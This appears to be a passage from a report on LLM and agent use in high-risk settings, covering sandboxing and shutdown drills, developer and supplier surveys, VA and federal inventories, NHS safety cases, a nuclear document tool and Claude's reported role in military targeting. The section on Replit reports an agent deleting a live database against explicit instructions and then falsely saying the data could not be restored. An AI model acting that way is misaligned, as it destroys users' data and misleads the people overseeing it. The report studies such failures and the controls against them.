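The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox. According to Turner, it describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. Each agent should have its own identity, short-lived credentials and a named person or group responsible for it. The NCSC also suggests running agents only during office hours at first, when more people are watching, and adding nights and weekends once the controls have worked. The hospital has fewer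 nurses on duty on Sunday night, so success on weekdays is not evidence of how the system will perform then.

Organisations should also be able to shut the system down immediately. Mascellino reports that this includes cutting an agent's network access and its connection to the model, because stopping one program may leave others running. In version A, the shutdown switch should cancel the credentials that the hospital uses to reach its supplier and make the queue ignore all labels.

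### When switching off is safe

Turning off the model prevents it from making new mistakes, but patients' messages keep arriving, so turning it off is a failsafe only if people can take over the work.

Utah already has a partial fallback. If Doctronic's system stopped, a pharmacist could give many patients an emergency supply, typically for 30 days, without a prescriber's permission. Patients with a regular doctor could then ask for a normal renewal. Those without one might struggle, because new patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, according to the AI office.

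Version A's fallback is the order-of-arrival queue with the guard and the two skims, which all work without the model. The remaining problem is nursing time. Suppose drafts cut the work on each message from three minutes to two, and managers reduce nursing time to match, from about 27 hours a day to 18. When the model is off, the nurses can handle only about 365 of the 550 daily messages. After three days, roughly 550 messages are waiting, five or six of them urgent. Switching the model back on doesn't clear this backlog, because 18 hours a day is just enough for the new messages. The group would need another 18 hours of nursing time to catch up.

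The board should therefore keep 27 hours of nurses' time available each day, even if the nurses spend some of it on work that can wait. It also needs an on-call list for the backlog after a longer failure, such as one that also takes down the message form.

The weekly shift without drafts keeps the nurses in practice, but it doesn't test the switch. Twice a year, once on a weekend, the group should turn the model off without warning for a full day. The drill succeeds if the labels stop affecting the queue within five minutes, nurses open every message within four hours, and no backlog remains the next morning. If it fails, the model stays off everywhere except the small group of clinics until the hospital passes a second drill.

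After a real fault, staff should also reread the messages the model handled since it last passed its morning test, starting with those it did not move forward. The full set is usually less than a day's worth, or about nine hours of work at a minute per message.

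## What organisations do in practice

Nobody keeps a complete record of where organisations use LLMs in high-risk work. Researchers have surveyed developers, a supplier has analysed its customers' usage, and auditors and governments have examined public bodies. Each method misses some uses, and most of the results also cover low-risk work.

### What developers report

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied people who build working agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and six with a pilot. They also surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies.

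Of the 60 respondents to a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, with strict tests before any change reached the live system.

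Teams also restricted what their agents could do. One agent investigates software failures but can only read the live systems and write a report for an engineer. Another has the same access rights as its user. Security agencies recommend limits like these, but the interviewed teams said they prioritised quality and correctness over security, which was largely a by-product.

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of risk, because it can send a patient the wrong reply in a single step. The survey also found that 69% of agents retrieve confidential data.

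Thirty-one people answered a question about how they evaluate their agents, and could choose several methods. People check the outputs in 74% of these systems, another LLM does so in 52%, and fixed rules do so in 42%. The 74% includes experts who reviewed outputs during development, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of agents need a person's approval for each action. With only 31 answers, the exact 95% interval for that figure would run from about 55% to 88%, even if the sample were random.

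Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases with expected answers of the kind the hospital group used to estimate its miss rate. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. In the survey, only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work. Without that comparison, an organisation can't tell whether the agent is safer than what it replaced.

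Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events and an online course at Berkeley, professional networks and social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas and worked for companies that allowed the interviews. By design, the main results leave out projects that never reached a pilot. The agents ran on models from 2025, and developers may let newer models take more steps. Pan and colleagues regard the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

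### What a supplier can see

A supplier can analyse what agents do instead of asking their developers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the systems of Anthropic's customers, based on each call's context. A tool call is a model's request for other software to do something, such as look up a record or send an email.

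By this classification, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person was involved in some way in 73% of calls. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of all actions.

That 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The percentage also depends heavily on what else the agents were doing. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and a programming agent may read and edit dozens of files in one task. If an agent opens 99 files and then sends one disastrous email, only 1% of its actions are irreversible. In version B of the hospital's system, every automatic reply would be irreversible.

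The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, those that ruled out human involvement were nearly always correct, but Claude sometimes classified a person as involved when none was. A customer's message in the input can look like supervision even if the customer doesn't know an agent is handling it. The figure could also be too low, because Anthropic can't see whether its own customers review the output later.

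People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The calls with the highest risk scores included showing patients' medical records to users, responding to fire emergencies and moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory. Anthropic could not tell which of these were simulations or tests, so even the supplier does not know how much its models are used for high-risk work.

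Anthropic can see more of how people use Claude Code, its own programming agent. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In another study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

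Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise agents actively and that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The company sells these agents and would benefit from such a policy, but its argument fits the evidence on approval fatigue. The argument applies best to programming, where people can test code before they release it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in medicine or law may take much more effort.

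### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

Auditors can find uses that an organisation has never classified as risky. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patients' information. In a January 2026 memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the VA Office of Inspector General warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

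The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, in June 2026. Staff had shared 135 prompts through an internal app, and inspectors judged 79 of them clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising patients' care and six for other purposes. The department did not review the prompts centrally or test what they produced, and it could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools.

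The VA was also testing Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. It rated the scribe high-impact under the OMB rules, which require minimum safeguards for tools with that rating. It did not rate the chat tools high-impact, even though most of the shared clinical prompts were for similar work. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. Inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that a clinician can paste into a patient's record.

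The VA had classified the product rather than how people used it. A first screening of the tool's role and the worst credible consequence of a wrong output would have caught this. The inspectors cite one study of AI-written clinical documentation in which 1.5% of the output was made up, and 44% of those errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

The department's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year. Inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. We can infer almost nothing from this about how often the chat tools caused harm, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the department could not identify which records AI had helped to write. Someone reporting a wrong dose might not know that a chat tool had put it in the record.

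One of the department's AI leaders told inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". In practice, that made the individual clinician the main safeguard, and nobody had measured how often clinicians caught errors. The department has since agreed to add AI to its incident reporting and to set rules for clinical use of the chat tools, with a target date of April 2027.

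The inspectors read documents and interviewed leaders but did not measure harm to patients. Staff volunteered the 135 prompts, so these may not reflect the mix of clinical uses across the department.

### Federal inventories

US agencies must publish lists of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory. The agencies rated 445 of these as high-impact. The lists cover every kind of AI, including software that helps doctors read breast scans. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An empty field may mean that the agency has no safeguard, or only that it did not report one.

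The OMB rules gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, compared the answers with the inventories, and published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it did with its high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
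| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short of the rules |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although monitoring plans were unfinished and there had been no independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had one deployed use that did not yet meet every requirement |
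| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory |
| Health, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce and Transportation | Gave no response and posted no updated inventory |

The Department of Health and Human Services had 447 active uses, the most of any agency, according to Government Executive (2026), so its missing update leaves a large gap.

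The deadline led some agencies to withdraw systems, which is more than most voluntary guidance has demonstrably achieved. But it also gave agencies a reason to reclassify uses as not high-impact, because doing so removes the duty to add safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) identifies 110 systems that were presumed to be high-impact but that agencies declared were not, about one for every four they rated as high-impact. Some of these decisions are surely right, since a tool in a medical department, for example, may only sort invoices.

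Brookings matched about 1,000 AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. That reason is weak if it means only that a person makes the final choice, because people tend to defer to automated systems. An agency should have to show how often its staff overrule the system when it is wrong.

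Agencies can also ask for a waiver, but FedScoop found hardly any. The Department of Energy had waived an independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not rate the tool as high-impact.

The inventories have other weaknesses. Agencies write their own entries, and some offices are unsure what to include. NASA reported 425 uses, about 24 times as many as the year before. A Brookings researcher quoted by FedScoop attributes the government-wide increase partly to NASA, and partly to better reporting and real growth. The VA could also complete every field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses while its chat tools had none of the same safeguards, because it had never rated those tools as high-impact. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report at all, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal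 government*.

### Safety assessments in English hospitals

England has had a legal duty of this kind since 2012. Before a National Health Service (NHS) body uses a digital tool in patient care, the manufacturer must assess the product's clinical risks, and the NHS body must assess the risks of using it in its own setting. Each assessment should produce a safety case.

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS bodies in early 2025. They received 204 replies, which reported 14,747 tools in use, counting a product once for each organisation that had it. Among tools with information about their two safety assessments, 17.3% had both and 70.1% had neither. In the median organisation, about a quarter of the tools had both.

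These figures cover all digital tools, and nobody knows how many of them contain an LLM. A missing safety case doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous, but some of the explanations are worrying. One organisation quoted by Oskrochi and colleagues reviewed its older systems only after a serious incident or further development. Another expected suppliers to provide their safety cases by default but did not record whether they had.

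The main reason may be a shortage of clinical safety officers, the clinicians who oversee these assessments. In August 2026, BMJ Group summarised a follow-up study which found that NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, had an average of 1.3 full-time officers and 107 tools each. Each full-time officer was therefore responsible for about 80 tools, which leaves less than three working days a year for each tool. Most officers also had other duties, so they had even less time than that. The researchers also blamed poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective processes.

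Organisations had a legal duty to reply, so this evidence is less selective than a voluntary survey, but 35 did not reply and others counted their tools differently. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust, which answered a similar request in July 2026, noted that the definition was inconsistent. It counted about 135 systems, of which 11 had both safety cases.

### Prototypes in building control

Research papers show what engineers have tried, but usually not what building owners use every day. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of LLMs in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. About half dealt with computer models of a building's energy use, and 15 dealt with control.

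Only four studies included a short trial in a real building, and none reported sustained use. Neubauer and colleagues judged no system ready for industry, three nearly ready and 63 suitable only for research. They have a category for LLMs that command safety-critical equipment without approval, and they consider autonomous operation by agents still at the research stage. For now, they would use LLMs to tidy up sensor names, find passages in manuals and advise operators, and would leave fast control to conventional methods.

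Researchers trained GPT-3.5 to diagnose faults and raised its accuracy on a standard test from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but they had to retrain it for other types of equipment. A system with several agents gave different recommendations from one run to the next. Agents also took seconds or minutes to respond, which is fine for reviewing last month's energy use but can be too slow for live monitoring.

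The review covers papers published up to March 2026, so many of the models are old. It includes only peer-reviewed work in English from one database, and a single reviewer classified the studies. A company that lets an LLM adjust its air conditioning has no obligation to publish the results, and may be less likely to do so if the trial goes badly. The review is therefore good evidence that public proof is lacking, but much weaker evidence that nobody has tried this.

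### Document search at a nuclear plant

Diablo Canyon in California was the first nuclear power plant in the US to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), estimates that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records and procedures. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) describes Neutron Enterprise, the tool PG&E bought from the startup Atomic Canyon to reduce that time.

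Neutron Enterprise uses models trained on nuclear vocabulary to find relevant documents, and it writes short summaries. It runs on computers at the plant, without cloud access, so that sensitive documents stay on site. PG&E began with public regulatory documents and planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports later in 2025. A PG&E vice-president said the tool was a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant right now.

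This follows official advice closely. The tool has a modest role, the project began with the least sensitive data, and staff can return to the old way of searching if the tool breaks down. A wrong summary doesn't change the document, so a careful engineer can still read the original.

Lauderdale argues that the search carries little risk because staff who can't find something can search as they did before. That works only if they notice that the search has failed. If the tool returns an old version of a procedure instead of the current one, a technician may follow the wrong instructions without realising it. PG&E could measure how often the tool misses documents by asking experienced staff to list those needed for a few hundred real questions and checking how many it finds.

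Oversight was partly informal. The state-appointed Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee learned about the deal from the media and had no safety concerns after two visits. Atomic Canyon briefed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voluntarily.

The decision to use the tool will be harder if its role grows. Executives told Utility Dive that it could eventually play a more direct part in building and operating nuclear plants. Tamara Kneese of the research organisation Data & Society doubts that PG&E would stop at one narrow task. Any new role should go through the first screening again.

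### Claude, Maven and the Minab strike

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Brookings mentions Wall Street Journal reports that the Pentagon had earlier used Claude, through a contract with Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

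Anthropic accepted military work but refused to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, saying current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, but said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The government then banned federal use of Anthropic's products. By April it was reconsidering the ban, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

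A strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. According to The Next Web, he also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

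The public therefore doesn't know whether Claude handled any information about the school, what Maven showed to the people who approved the strike, or how long they spent on it. The average of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how carefully anyone checked this target, because many people can work at once and planners may have prepared targets in advance.

The answers would point to different failures. If the system displayed old images without their dates, a simple software check could have blocked the target or sent it back for new intelligence. If the reviewers saw a warning but had no time to investigate, the military needed more reviewers or fewer targets. If Claude summarised a report and left out the school, the military should have tested its summaries for omissions. And if Claude had no part in it, we can learn nothing about language models from the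 strike, although we might still learn a lot about Maven.

Anthropic's limit concerns who makes the final decision, so it does not prevent a strike when a hurried officer approves the wrong target. Missy Cummings's proposed ban on generative AI in weapons goes further, because it would also cover AI that directs or guides a weapon. A person also makes the final decision at Diablo Canyon, but an engineer there who doubts a summary can usually take another hour to check the document, whereas nobody can reverse a missile strike.

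The case also shows the limits of relying on a supplier's terms of use. If the supplier's chief executive cannot find out what its model did, only the organisation using the model can keep the necessary log.

### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin described on X how an agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools, had deleted the live database of an app he was building. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had told the agent several times not to make changes without his permission. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

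Only Lemkin's instruction protected the live data, and the agent did not follow it. The development database was not separate from the one for real users. If it had been, the agent could have deleted every test record without affecting a customer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate the two databases automatically.

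The data loss was temporary because the backup worked, but the agent's false statement could easily have persuaded a less persistent user to give up. An organisation should therefore test how to restore its data without asking the agent. It should also keep backups where the agent cannot delete them, since an agent with permission to delete both the data and the backups could destroy them in the same task.

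### Refusals, near misses and uses that nobody counts

Official guidance is to keep agents to low-risk tasks and LLMs away from safety decisions. The developers whom Pan and colleagues studied mostly keep their agents under tight control. The gap between guidance and practice is wider where high-risk uses began without anyone deciding on them or doing a first screening. VA clinicians began writing notes with a general chat tool, and English hospitals deployed thousands of digital tools without the required assessments.

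More guidance would probably do little about this. English hospitals have had a clear legal duty for more than a decade, but they have few safety officers, and no central body checks whether they comply. The US deadline seems to have had more effect because agencies had to publish something, and journalists could compare it with the previous version.

None of these sources includes a count of the projects that organisations refused. Pan and colleagues excluded them from their main results, and agencies have no list of the proposals they turned down. Without these records, nobody can tell whether organisations are rejecting dangerous systems or never considering the question. The harm from refusing a good system is also hidden, because the delays it would have spared patients are recorded as ordinary ones. An organisation could fill its own part of this gap by writing a short entry for each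 refusal, about four lines in the case of the hospital group's rejection of version B, that gives the task, the proposed role, the reason and what it did instead.

Near misses are just as hard to find. A doctor who notices a made-up symptom in a draft will normally delete it, and nobody else learns that the model made the mistake. Serious incidents often become public only when the victim describes them, as Binance did after its theft and Lemkin after losing his data. These accounts can show which safeguard was missing, but not how often such failures happen. Utah's prescription pilot is unusual in requiring monthly reports from the start.

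Some staff also use AI without telling anyone, perhaps through a personal account on their phone. If a nurse pastes a patient's message into a chatbot at home, that won't appear in an inventory of approved tools or in a supplier's classification of tool calls. A hospital could choose 200 recent notes at random and ask the staff who wrote them whether they had used AI, promising that nobody would be punished. If the answer was yes for 30 notes (an invented figure), the true share of notes written with AI would probably be between 10% and 21%, or higher if some staff did not believe the promise.
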